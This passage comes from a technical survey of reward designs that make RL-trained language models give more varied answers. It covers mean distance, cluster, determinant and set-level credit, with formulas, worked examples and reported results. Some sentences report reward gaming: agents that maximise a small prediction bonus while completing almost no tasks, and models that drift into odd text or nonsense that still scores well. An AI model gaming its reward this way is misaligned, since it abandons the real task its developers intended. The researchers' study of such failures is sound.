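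| Distance from centre, rescaled (PPR-GDE) | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| Reward divided by similarity (DRA-GRPO) | 0.22 | 0.33 | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| Frequency (GAPO) | 0.67 | 1.17 | −0.17 | +0.33 |

Every formula gives B and C higher scores than A. If training then divides by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, every row becomes −0.71 for A and +1.41 for B and C. These values stay the same even if different themes are only 0.12 apart instead of 0.6, and wording alone could easily produce a gap of 0.12.

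Li and colleagues drop the division in DARLING because dividing magnifies noise in the reward. On NoveltyBench, their 8-billion-parameter model gave 3.35 distinct answers out of ten with the division and 5.49 without it. With the four-word measure, it gave 2.79 with the division and 3.59 without it. Dropping the division made little difference in mathematics, where a checker gives exact rewards of 0 or 1.

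Without the division, the size of the scores matters. The gap between B and A is 0.11 under DRA-GRPO and 1.00 under PPR-GDE, so a weight that suits one formula may be far too large or too small for another.

### What each score rewards in the long run

The example puts all themes equally far apart, so it doesn't show an important difference between the scores. Some themes lie between others. Suppose one theme is a ghost story, another is a smuggling story, and a third combines them, with smugglers who fake a ghost to keep people away. We can place them on a line, with the ghost story at 0, the blend at 0.5 and the smuggling story at 1, and use the gap between two answers' positions as their distance.

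Let the model choose the ghost story with probability $p$, the blend with probability $q$ and the smuggling story with probability $r$. Two independent answers are then on average

$$E = 2\left(\tfrac12 pq + \tfrac12 qr + pr\right) = q(1-q) + 2pr$$

apart. For any given $q$, the product $pr$ is largest when the two ends are equally common, so that $p = r = (1-q)/2$. Substituting this gives

$$E = q(1-q) + \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} = \frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

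The average distance is largest at $q = 0$, where half the answers are ghost stories and half are smuggling stories. It is 0.5 for that mix but only 0.444 when the model divides its answers evenly among the three themes, so the mix with the highest average distance leaves out one theme.

Training on mean distance leads to this mix. When the two ends are equally common, an answer at either end has an expected score of 0.5, whatever the value of $q$. The blend has an expected score of $(1-q)/2$, which is lower by $q/2$, so training keeps reducing its share. The disadvantage shrinks as that share falls, so the blend fades slowly, and even a small lead in quality can keep it from disappearing. If the reward is quality plus the full dispersion score, and the blend's quality is 0.05 higher, its share settles at 10%. PPR-GDE and DRA-GRPO also favor the extremes, because they rank equally good answers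 by mean distance.

Cluster labels remove the problem. Each pair of different themes now counts as 1, so the expected distance is the probability that two answers belong to different themes:

$$E = 1 - (p^2 + q^2 + r^2)$$

The sum of squares is smallest when the three probabilities are equal. An even split gives an average score of 0.667, while dropping the blend and splitting evenly between the other two themes gives 0.5. A theme with probability $p$ has an expected score of $1-p$, so rarer themes score higher on average until all three are equally common. GAPO's frequency reward has the same effect on valid answers.

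The nearest-peer score also keeps the model writing blended stories, provided the group is large enough. If the model writes only ghost and smuggling stories in groups of six, they score about 0.03 on average, because nearly all of them have a match in the group. A single blended story in such a group would score 0.5, so the blend returns, and its share settles at about 33%. In a group of two, each story has only one peer, so the score equals mean distance and the blend disappears again.

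A builder who wants to keep mean distance can cap the distance between each pair of answers at the point where people consider them different. With a cap of 0.5 in this example, every pair of different themes is 0.5 apart and the even split scores highest. The cap of 1 that Albalak and colleagues use would change nothing here, and it is probably too high to matter for most real groups, since even the human-written stories described earlier were only 0.59 apart on average.

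Chen and colleagues argue that their formula should make every region of good answers contribute about equally to each update. A model samples its common answers more often, so those answers would otherwise contribute more. The total similarity in the denominator estimates how densely the model samples the region around an answer, so dividing by it should cancel the imbalance.

The cancellation is exact within a group only if answers on the same theme have a similarity of 1 and answers on different themes have a similarity of 0. Each of the four A stories would then receive 1/4, and B and C 1 each, so every theme would total 1. With the similarities in the example, the A stories total 0.89 and B receives 0.33. Theme A's total falls from four times B's to 2.7 times B's, so most of the imbalance remains. A similarity measure that drops to nearly zero between different ideas would fit the argument's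 assumption better than the cosine does.

### Distance from peers and distance from old answers

All of these scores measure spread, meaning how far the current answers lie from one another. A separate quantity, deviation, measures how far an answer lies from those of the reference model. Albalak and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt from the model before training, store them, and compute

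$$\text{Dev}_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} d(y_i, y_k^{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the reference model writes only haunted-ship stories. In the original group of six, the average spread is 0.40 and the average deviation is 0.27, because the four A stories resemble the reference model's. If all six stories were about a shipwrecked doctor, the deviation would rise to 0.6 because the idea is new, but the spread would fall to 0.1 because the stories all share it.

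An answer's deviation is measured against stored answers that never change, so unlike its spread score, it doesn't fall as the answer becomes popular. Deviation is therefore a fixed reward, and the earlier argument about collapse applies to it. With a penalty weight of 0.05 and no other reward, an idea that is 0.1 farther from the stored answers than a rival idea becomes about seven times as likely relative to that rival.

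Albalak and colleagues trained DGRPO and DARLING with and without deviation as an extra factor in the reward, then sampled 64 answers per prompt from each model. In these tests, they measured an answer's deviation as its distance to the closest of 64 answers from the original model. The table shows distances multiplied by 100 and quality on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Deviation | Spread | Distinct answers of 64 | Quality |
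|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGRPO | 14.1 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 87.5 |
| DGRPO with deviation | 25.6 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 77.3 |
| DARLING | 10.1 | 11.7 | 20.5 | 93.6 |
| DARLING with deviation | 24.7 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 88.4 |

Deviation increased the number of distinct answers for DARLING but not for DGRPO, where the small drop is within the margin of error. DGRPO's spread still rose, which fits the derivation above showing that average distance can grow without any new ideas. Quality fell for both methods.

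Larger groups separated deviation from spread more clearly. When Albalak and colleagues increased the group size of DGRPO with deviation from 8 to 64, deviation rose from 25.6 to 33.5, but spread fell steadily, the number of distinct answers ended at 24.5, and quality dropped to 69.1. They take this as evidence that reinforcing particular successful answers eventually limits creativity. The fixed deviation term is another possible cause, since a larger group gives a more precise estimate of which answers lie farthest from the old ones. They varied the group size only with deviation in the reward, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

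Deviation suits tasks where the usual answers have little value, such as proposing research ideas that a team hasn't already heard from the model, but it needs a spread score alongside it. Spread alone is safer for gift suggestions or stories, where the most common answer is often good, because it lets the model keep that answer as one of several.

### Why a collapsed group gives no signal

If all six stories are about the haunted ship and each pair is 0.1 apart, every story gets the same score under every formula, so the scores cancel out of the advantage no matter how large their weight is. The score can favor a rare idea only after the model has produced it.

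In practice, embedding distances are never exactly equal. Six paraphrases might lie between 0.05 and 0.06 from their centre, and without the threshold, PPR-GDE's rescaling would turn that range into scores from 0 to 1. The threshold prevents this by giving every response in such a group a zero. But a group just above the threshold still gets the full range of scores, while one just below it gets no dispersion reward. Unscaled distances avoid this jump, provided training also leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

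A rare idea is more likely to appear in a larger group of responses. If the model produces an idea with probability $p$, a group of $n$ responses contains it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. An idea that comes up 1% of the time has an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight and a 47% chance in a group of 64. With a model as repetitive as Claude Sonnet 4.6, many groups of eight would contain only one idea. It is therefore better to use the dispersion reward from the beginning of reinforcement learning than to add it after the answers have become repetitive.

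Small groups also give noisy scores when several ideas appear. In groups of eight, a theme with a 30% share has an expected cluster score of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so a common theme will sometimes look rare. Only averaging over many groups corrects this error.

Sampling settings also matter, because the model can learn from dispersion only when the responses in a group really vary. *Forty Shades of Blue* therefore samples at temperature 1 from the model's full distribution. Albalak and colleagues also use temperature 1, but at each step they exclude the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 10% of the probability. This protects against nonsense, but it can also keep a rare idea out of the group if its opening word is unlikely.

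Training on some prompts can make a model's answers more varied on others, including prompts where it has collapsed to a single answer. Anschel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B 100 times to pick one of the eight planets, and it chose the same planet every time, so its own samples on that prompt would have given it nothing to learn from. They then trained it with GAPO on random lists of 4 to 12 items that didn't include planets. Afterwards, its most frequent choice of planet made up 22% of its answers. Across ten lists from unseen categories, its average divergence from an even split fell from 0.43 to 0.06, where zero is perfectly even. It also gave more varied answers to open requests such as naming a city.

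## Combining dispersion with quality

A dispersion score alone rewards nonsense as readily as a new idea, so training has to combine it with a quality score. Developers can add the two scores, multiply them, or reward dispersion only when a response meets a quality threshold. These rules differ in how far they let the model lower quality to increase dispersion.

The difference is easiest to see in a model that has only two ideas for a prompt. Suppose the ideas are at distance 1 from each other and the model chooses the first with probability $p$. The expected dispersion score is then $1-p$ for the first idea and $p$ for the second. Training increases the share of whichever idea has the higher reward, until the rewards are equal or one idea disappears. The table gives the resulting shares for two good ideas, with quality scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and for a good idea paired with a poor one that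 scores 0.1. The calculation leaves out the KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Two good ideas (0.8 and 0.7) | Good and poor idea (0.8 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| Sum, weight 0.2 | 75/25 | 100/0 |
| Sum, weight 1 | 55/45 | 85/15 |
| Sum, weight 10 | 50.5/49.5 | 53.5/46.5 |
| Product | 53/47 | 89/11 |
| Gate at 0.5, weight 1 | 55/45 | 100/0 |
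| Gate at 0.5, weight 10 | 50.5/49.5 | 100/0 |

### A weighted sum

The simplest rule adds the dispersion score $D_i$ to the quality score $Q_i$ with a weight $\lambda$:

$$R_i = Q_i + \lambda D_i$$

A common answer still earns its full quality score under this rule, and a group that contains only one idea can still show the model which version of it is best. The weight also has a concrete meaning. In the two-idea example, the first idea's share settles at

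$$p = \frac12 + \frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{2\lambda}$$

so the second idea disappears once its quality lags by $\lambda$ or more. A weight of 0.2 keeps the good idea that lags by 0.1 and drops the poor one that lags by 0.7. If the ideas are only 0.3 apart, as embeddings often place them, the largest lag an idea can survive shrinks to $0.3\lambda$.

Reward models have no fixed scale, however. A gap of 0.5 may separate two good stories on one prompt and a story from gibberish on another, yet the same weight applies to both prompts. *Forty Shades of Blue*, the paper behind MoDA, tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-8B on weighted sums of the two rewards, using three weights, and on each reward alone. MoDA samples each response in a group with a numbered role prompt, such as "You are role 1", so the table gives accuracy with and without a role prompt. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks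 of general ability, and distance is the mean cosine distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Training | Accuracy without role | Accuracy with role | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Sum, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Dispersion only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |

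At weight 1 the sum increased variety modestly, and at weight 10 it did no better than ignoring quality. A distance near 1 means the answers have almost nothing in common, which is unlikely if they all address the same question. The damage appeared almost entirely under the role prompts, which the model was trained on. A better weight may lie between 1 and 10, but each of these runs took about a day on four H200 GPUs, so finding it would take a lot of compute.

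### A product

DARLING multiplies the scores instead:

$$R_i = Q_i D_i$$

Li and colleagues chose the product because it doesn't require choosing a weight or putting dispersion and quality on the same scale. In the two-idea example, each idea's share settles in proportion to its quality, so the first idea's share is $p = Q_1/(Q_1+Q_2)$.

They compared it with a sum of the two rewards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before adding the rewards, they standardized each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

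| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Standardized sum | 53.2% | 69.2% | 5.23 |
| Product | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Adding the quality and dispersion scores and multiplying them both beat rewarding quality alone by a wide margin. The difference between the two rules is small, and on the creative writing prompts it is well within the error of three to four points. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewarding dispersion at all, and a sum can work about as well as a product once the two scores are on matching scales.

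The product also depends on a hidden weight, the zero point of the quality scale. Adding 10 to every quality score changes nothing in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes it. Under the product, it raises the poor idea's share in the two-idea example from 11% to 48%, because the quality scores become 10.8 and 10.1, which are nearly equal. Negative scores, which many reward models produce, cause a worse problem. An answer with quality −1 gets a reward of −0.4 if its dispersion score is 0.4 and −1 if it is 1, so the reward favors the more common of two equally bad answers. Anyone using the product should first map quality onto a range that starts at zero for a worthless answer.

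A checker's rewards of 0 and 1 meet that condition, but another weakness appears when all eight solutions to a maths problem use the same strategy. Every dispersion score is then 0, so correct and incorrect solutions both earn 0 and training does not favour the correct ones.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general objection, that multiplying quality by distance can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a model gives a good answer, worth 1, with probability $p$ and otherwise a worthless one, and the distance between the two answers is 1. Its average reward is then $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time but about 0.01 for one that is right 99% of the time. The highest reward, 0.5, still goes to a sensible model that splits its answers evenly between two good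 ideas, but before a model reaches that point, its average reward can rise while its quality falls.

They also point out that the usual update is biased because it treats each response's reward as fixed, leaving out how that response changes its peers' dispersion scores. In this example, the bias happens to help. The worthless answer always earns 0 and the good one earns $1-p$, so GRPO keeps making the good answer more likely even as the average reward falls. This is a reason to track quality separately, since the combined reward doesn't show whether the model is improving.

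### A quality gate

A gate pays for dispersion only when quality reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_i = Q_i + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[Q_i \ge \tau]\,D_i$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A poor answer gains nothing from being unusual, so in the two-idea example the poor idea disappears at either weight. In mathematics the checker serves as the threshold, and a method called DIVER gives a dispersion reward only to correct answers.

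Evidence from a different pair of rewards supports the idea. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems correctly and within 4,000 tokens. Staying short was much easier to learn than being correct, and halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with ordinary GRPO, but many more answers ran over the limit. Dispersion is probably easy to learn too, since a model can raise it with almost any change to the text.

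MoDA sets a separate threshold for each prompt, because a reward model's typical scores differ from prompt to prompt. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt five times and the reward model scores the answers. From their minimum, mean and maximum, MoDA computes a threshold and a scale:

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - s_{\text{mean}}), \qquad \sigma = \gamma\,(s_{\text{mean}} - s_{\min} + \epsilon)$$

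The constant $\alpha$ moves the threshold up from the worst reference answer, $\gamma$ controls how quickly the quality reward levels off, and $\epsilon$ keeps $\sigma$ above zero. A response with score $s_i$ and a halved distance $D_i$ to its nearest peer then earns

$$R_i = \mu\tanh\!\left(\frac{s_i-\tau}{\sigma}\right) + 100\cdot\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]\,D_i + \text{penalties}$$

The tanh function keeps the quality term between $-\mu$ and $\mu$. Improving a response that is below the threshold still raises its reward, while improving one far above it adds little. The penalties apply to excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting.

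Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, and the reference answers score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The threshold is then 3 and the scale is about 2. A response that scores 2 gets a quality reward of −0.46 and no dispersion reward. A response that scores 5 gets a quality reward of 0.76, and one that scores 9 gets just under 1. If two responses pass the threshold and are at cosine distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from their nearest peers, their dispersion rewards are 5 and 10. That difference is larger than the full range of the quality reward, so dispersion largely determines which of the passing responses training reinforces.

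With this gate, the model in the ablation reached 73.2% accuracy without a role and 71.6% with one, at a distance of 0.257. The weight of 100, which ruined the results with the sum, did no visible harm here. The accuracy lead over the sum with weight 1 is less certain, because the gated model may have trained for longer. The other ablation models trained for two epochs, and *Forty Shades of Blue* gives the same 73.2% for its main model, which trained for four.

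Even with a gate, noise in the reward model can put two equally good responses on opposite sides of the threshold, so that only one gets a dispersion reward. A threshold based on five reference answers is also unreliable, because one bad answer can lower it a lot. If the five score 2, 6, 6, 6 and 6, the threshold in the example above falls to 2.4, and responses far worse than usual can pass.

A large dispersion weight lets the model trade quality for dispersion until quality falls to the threshold. One of MoDA's results fits this pattern. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, MoDA training raised the distance between its NoveltyBench answers from 0.26 to 0.80, but their quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When it answered without reasoning, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47, so MoDA training doesn't always lower quality.

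A related approach makes quality a constraint on the whole model instead of on each response. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximizes the model's entropy while holding quality to a required level. This replaces the weight with a quality target. However, entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible texts, so it also rises when the model merely rewords the same idea.

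### How normalization cancels the weight

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make the weight in a sum meaningless. If every response in a group has the same quality $Q$, the reward is $Q + \lambda D_i$. Subtracting the mean removes $Q$, and the standard deviation of the rewards is $\lambda$ times that of the dispersion scores, so

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(D_i - \text{mean}(D))}{\lambda\,\text{std}(D)} = \frac{D_i - \text{mean}(D)}{\text{std}(D)}$$

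In the group of six lighthouse stories, dispersion scores of 0.3 and 0.6 therefore become advantages of −0.71 and +1.41 whether the weight is 0.001 or 100. Without the division, the advantages are $-0.1\lambda$ and $+0.2\lambda$, so they scale with the weight $\lambda$.

When the stories differ slightly in quality, the weight matters again, but its effect is abrupt. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two rare stories earn 0.03 more for dispersion than the common ones. If their quality is 0.02 lower, they stay slightly ahead, and the division still gives the common stories −0.71 and the rare ones +1.41. If their quality is 0.04 lower, the signs flip and the rare stories get −1.41. A quality difference that could easily be noise therefore determines whether training pushes the model fully towards the rare themes or fully away from them.

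The balance between the two rewards depends on how $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of dispersion compares with the standard deviation of quality, and both standard deviations vary from group to group. According to *MO-GRPO* (2025), the same problem arises with any combination of rewards, because GRPO's advantage favors the reward with the higher variance.

This risk is especially high for maths problems, because the answers in a group are often all equal in quality. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with rewards of 0 and 1, a group produces no update if its answers are all right or all wrong. They estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 problems that this happens in 44% of groups of eight. Adding an ungated dispersion reward would give these groups an update that depends only on dispersion, so when every answer is wrong,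 the model would learn to give more varied wrong answers.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows that such groups can badly distort training. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents also received a small extra reward for correctly predicting what they would observe next, which could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. Whenever all the attempts in a group failed, dividing by the standard deviation scaled this extra reward up to full strength. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks, with success rates of 1% or less at all three weights Wang tried (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1). When only the division was removed, the agents performed as well as ones trained without the extra reward.

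The weight cancels in this way only when the extra reward accounts for most of the variation within a group. Wang didn't test dispersion rewards. They are safer in one respect, because their scores even out as the ideas become equally common, but the division also magnifies the chance differences that remain in a small group.

This helps explain why dropping the division gave DARLING so many more distinct answers but hardly changed the count for quality-only training. When all eight responses express different ideas, their dispersion scores are equal and they differ only in quality. The division then turns small, noisy quality differences into strong preferences, which starts the collapse again. Li and colleagues also found that dropping the division improved quality, raising the win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.6% to 55.2% for DARLING and from 48.7% to 52.6% for quality-only training. They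 found that the division makes no difference in mathematics, but they were training on correctness alone, so this doesn't show that the division is harmless when dispersion is part of the reward.

Dropping the division can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model produced the right format 76% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO, but never when trained with GRPO without the division. A plausible reason is that the format reward was too small to have much effect unless the division magnified it. A dispersion reward with a low weight could have little effect for the same reason.

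Their own method, GDPO, standardizes each reward separately within the group and only then applies the weights:

$$A_i = w_Q\,\frac{Q_i-\text{mean}(Q)}{\text{std}(Q)} + w_D\,\frac{D_i-\text{mean}(D)}{\text{std}(D)}$$

A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch. In the lighthouse group, quality now contributes nothing, and the advantages before this step are $-0.71\,w_D$ and $+1.41\,w_D$, so the weight matters again. But dividing within each group still magnifies the noise in each reward, and quality scores that differ by 0.001 count as much as scores that differ by 1. With a noisy reward model, it is safer to measure the typical spread of each reward over many groups from the starting model and divide by those fixed numbers throughout training, instead of dividing within each group.

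### Choosing the settings

Developers have to set the weight, the gate threshold, the normalization and the KL penalty together, because changing one can undo the effect of another. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps advantages around 1 in size, however small the rewards are. Without that division, advantages can be as small as 0.01, and the same KL coefficient constrains the model far more strongly. MoDA uses a coefficient of 0.01 with the division, and DARLING uses 0.001 for chat without it. Group size also matters because it determines how noisy the dispersion scores are.

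| Setting | Symptom if too low or absent | Symptom if too high or present |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion weight | The number of distinct ideas falls as it does in quality-only training | Distances approach 1 while quality collapses |
| Gate threshold | Almost every response passes, and quality drifts down | Few responses pass, and variety falls as it does without a dispersion reward |
| Division by the standard deviation | The model never learns the reward with the smaller range | Changing the weight has little effect, and noise drives the updates |
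| KL penalty | Answers switch language or drift into odd text that still scores well | Both rewards level off early, and the starting model's favorite ideas remain dominant |

Several of these symptoms look alike in the total reward, so a training log should record quality and dispersion separately. It should also record the standard deviation of each weighted reward within groups and the share of responses that pass the gate. If dispersion's weighted standard deviation is many times that of quality in most groups, dispersion is already determining the updates. Lowering its weight can help if training doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. If training does divide by it and quality is nearly equal within groups, only a different normalization will help.

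## Rewarding the whole set instead of each response

A dispersion score belongs to a single response, although what a developer usually wants is a good set, such as eight stories with five themes among them. A set-level objective states that goal directly. It gives one score $f$ to a whole set of $n$ responses and trains the model to maximize the expected score,

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\left[f(y_1,\dots,y_n)\right]$$

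where the model draws the responses independently. If $f$ is the average quality of the set, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the expected average over a set equals the expected quality of one response. The objective is new only when the value of a response depends on the others beside it. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the name set reinforcement learning for those cases.

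GRPO still updates the model one response at a time, so every such method has to turn the set's score into credit for each response in it.

### From a set's score to credit for one response

The exact gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(f - b)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log\pi(y_i)\right]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, usually the average score over many sets, and $\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$ is the direction that makes response $y_i$ more likely. Every response in a set gets the same signal, $f-b$. If the six lighthouse stories form a more varied set than usual, the update raises the probability of the four haunted-ship stories along with the two rare ones. The rare themes become more probable only because they appear more often in varied sets than in repetitive ones, and it takes many sets per prompt to learn from that difference.

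Orney and colleagues get many sets out of few responses. They sample a response group of size $N$, form every subset of size $n$, and score each subset. The credit for response $i$ is the average score of the subsets that contain it, minus the average over all subsets:

$$C_i = \underset{G \ni y_i}{\text{mean}}\, f(G) - \underset{G}{\text{mean}}\, f(G)$$

Eight responses form 70 subsets of four, and each response belongs to 35 of them. $C_i$ then replaces the advantage in GRPO.

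The other common method is the leave-one-out contribution. It scores the whole group $Y$ with a function $F$, removes one response, and scores what remains:

$$\Delta_i = F(Y) - F(Y\setminus\{y_i\})$$

Removing one of several near-copies costs the set little and may even raise its score, while removing the only smuggling story leaves a gap.

### Mean distance already follows a set-level gradient

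Take subsets of two, and let the score of a pair be the distance between its members. Response $i$ belongs to $N-1$ pairs, and their average score is its mean distance to its peers, $D_i$. The average over all pairs is the average of the $D_i$, so

$$C_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i,y_j) - \text{mean}(D) = D_i - \text{mean}(D)$$

The simplest dispersion reward, mean distance, is already a set-level method, because it produces exactly this advantage when training subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

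The result also partly resolves the previous section's objection that the usual update leaves out how a response changes its peers' scores. With a symmetric distance, the omitted part equals the included part, because $d(y_i,y_j)$ counts once in the score of $y_i$ and once in the score of $y_j$. The update therefore has the right direction but half the length. A developer who adds $\lambda D_i$ to the quality reward is in effect maximizing average quality plus $\lambda/2$ times the expected distance between two answers.

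Leave-one-out credit leads to the same place. If $F$ is the mean distance over all pairs, removing response $i$ takes away $N-1$ distances that sum to $(N-1)D_i$, and a little algebra gives

$$\Delta_i = \frac{2}{N-2}\left(D_i - \text{mean}(D)\right)$$

In the lighthouse group, each haunted-ship story gets −0.05 and each rare story +0.10, half of what mean distance gives them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, use this form to train a model that rewrites worked solutions into varied training data. They compute the contribution only among rewrites that pass a correctness check, which makes it a gated reward, and they replace negative contributions with zero. Replacing them changes the method, because a near-copy from the largest cluster then receives the same reward as a response of average distance.

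Rewarding the whole set differs from rewarding each response only when the set's score is more than an average over pairs of responses, or when quality is not simply added to that score.

### SetPO's leave-one-out credit

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, a different team from the one behind DARLING, apply leave-one-out credit to mathematics. Their set score measures crowding. If $m_i$ is the average similarity of response $i$ to its peers, on a scale from 0 to 1, the set scores

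$$F(Y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1+m_i)$$

The logarithm makes the score fall fastest when an isolated response starts to gain neighbors. SetPO computes $\Delta_i$ from this score and adds $\lambda\Delta_i$ to the ordinary advantage. Because SetPO adds the credit after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, the division can't cancel $\lambda$. In the lighthouse group, the credits are only −0.03 and +0.06, while an ordinary advantage is around 1.

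*SetPO* reports training on grade-school maths problems with groups of six answers, and testing on six benchmarks that range in difficulty up to competition problems. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy over five random seeds. DAPO refines GRPO by, among other changes, discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Model size | GRPO | GRPO with SetPO | DAPO | DAPO with SetPO |
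|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 43.4% | 46.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| 7 billion | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.7% | 53.8% |

Variety in training therefore seems to help even when a user samples only one answer. The gain over the stronger baseline is about two points at both model sizes, much less than the 5.6 points over GRPO at 7 billion parameters. SetPO has no quality gate, so under plain GRPO its credit is the only training signal even in groups where every answer is wrong. DAPO avoids this by removing those groups.

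The clearest evidence that SetPO increases variety comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With groups of seven, SetPO raised the number of puzzles with at least two different correct solutions from 351 to 415. On those puzzles, the average number of different solutions rose from 2.3 to 3.5. Solutions can be checked and counted without an embedding, so this result doesn't depend on the measure used in training.

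### Volume instead of distance

Although *SetPO* presents its score as an alternative to pairwise methods, the score depends on each response only through its average similarity to the others. That leaves a blind spot, which it shares with mean distance. Compare two groups of six:

- Three identical answers and three other identical answers, with the two kinds at distance 1.
- Six different answers, each at distance 0.6 from all the others.

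The first group has nine pairs at distance 1 and six at distance 0, so its mean distance is $9/15 = 0.6$, the same as the second group's. SetPO's score is −0.34 for both, even though the first group contains two ideas and the second contains six.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use a determinant to tell such groups apart. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), scales each response's embedding to length 1 and fills a matrix $L$ with the dot products of these embeddings. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two responses, the determinant is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 if the responses are identical and 1 if the embeddings are at a right angle. For three responses, it is 0 when one embedding lies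 in the plane of the other two.

The objective adds the logarithm of the determinant, weighted by $\alpha$, to the rewards. Two identical answers would make the determinant 0 and its logarithm minus infinity, so DQO adds the identity matrix first and uses $\log\det(L+I)$. In the group with two clusters, two eigenvalues of $L$ are 3 and the other four are 0. The determinant of $L+I$ is $4\times4 = 16$, and its logarithm is 2.77. In the group with six ideas, one eigenvalue is 3 and the other five are 0.6, which gives a determinant of $4\times1.6^5 \approx 41.9$ and a logarithm of 3.74.

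DQO assigns credit by leaving one response out:

$$\Delta_i = \log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)} = \log(1+\rho_i)$$

The second form follows from a standard identity for determinants. The quantity $\rho_i$ is the error left after approximating the embedding of response $i$ by a weighted sum of its peers' embeddings, including a penalty on large weights. Unlike the mean distance to the peers, $\rho_i$ measures how much of the response's embedding the peers' embeddings cannot reproduce in combination.

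It also follows that the credit lies between $\log(1+1/N)$ and $\log 2$, or between 0.22 and 0.69 in a group of four. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues prove a looser upper limit, $\log(1+N)$, which grows with the group's size. A builder can use the narrower range to choose $\alpha$, because it shows how much reward dispersion can add.

The difference between two set scores doesn't show which response training will favor, so the table gives the credit for each story in an example group. The group contains three identical haunted-ship stories, two identical smuggling stories at distance 1 from them, and one story on a new theme at distance 0.6 from all the others. The credits for mean distance and DQO have the group mean subtracted.

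| Response | Mean distance | SetPO | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each haunted-ship story | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Each smuggling story | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| The new theme | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.21 |

Mean distance and SetPO favor the smaller of the two existing clusters and give no credit to the new theme, whereas DQO gives the new theme nearly all its positive credit.

### The city experiment and DQO's other results

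Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this difference by training models to recommend a city to visit, with a short reason. They trained one with GRPO on quality alone, one with a version of DQO that uses mean pairwise distance, and one with DQO using the determinant, then sampled 100 answers from each.

| Training | Cities recommended in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
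| Pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

Training with pairwise distance produced mostly two cities, as the two-cluster argument predicts. Both are in the American South, which is a little odd because the clusters should be far apart, but the embedding also covers the stated reason, so the answers could differ there. The determinant produced eleven cities, though most of the extra ones were rare. The probability that two answers name different cities was 6% after quality-only training, 62% with pairwise distance and 71% with the determinant. By that measure, most of the improvement came from adding a dispersion reward rather than from the choice of which one.

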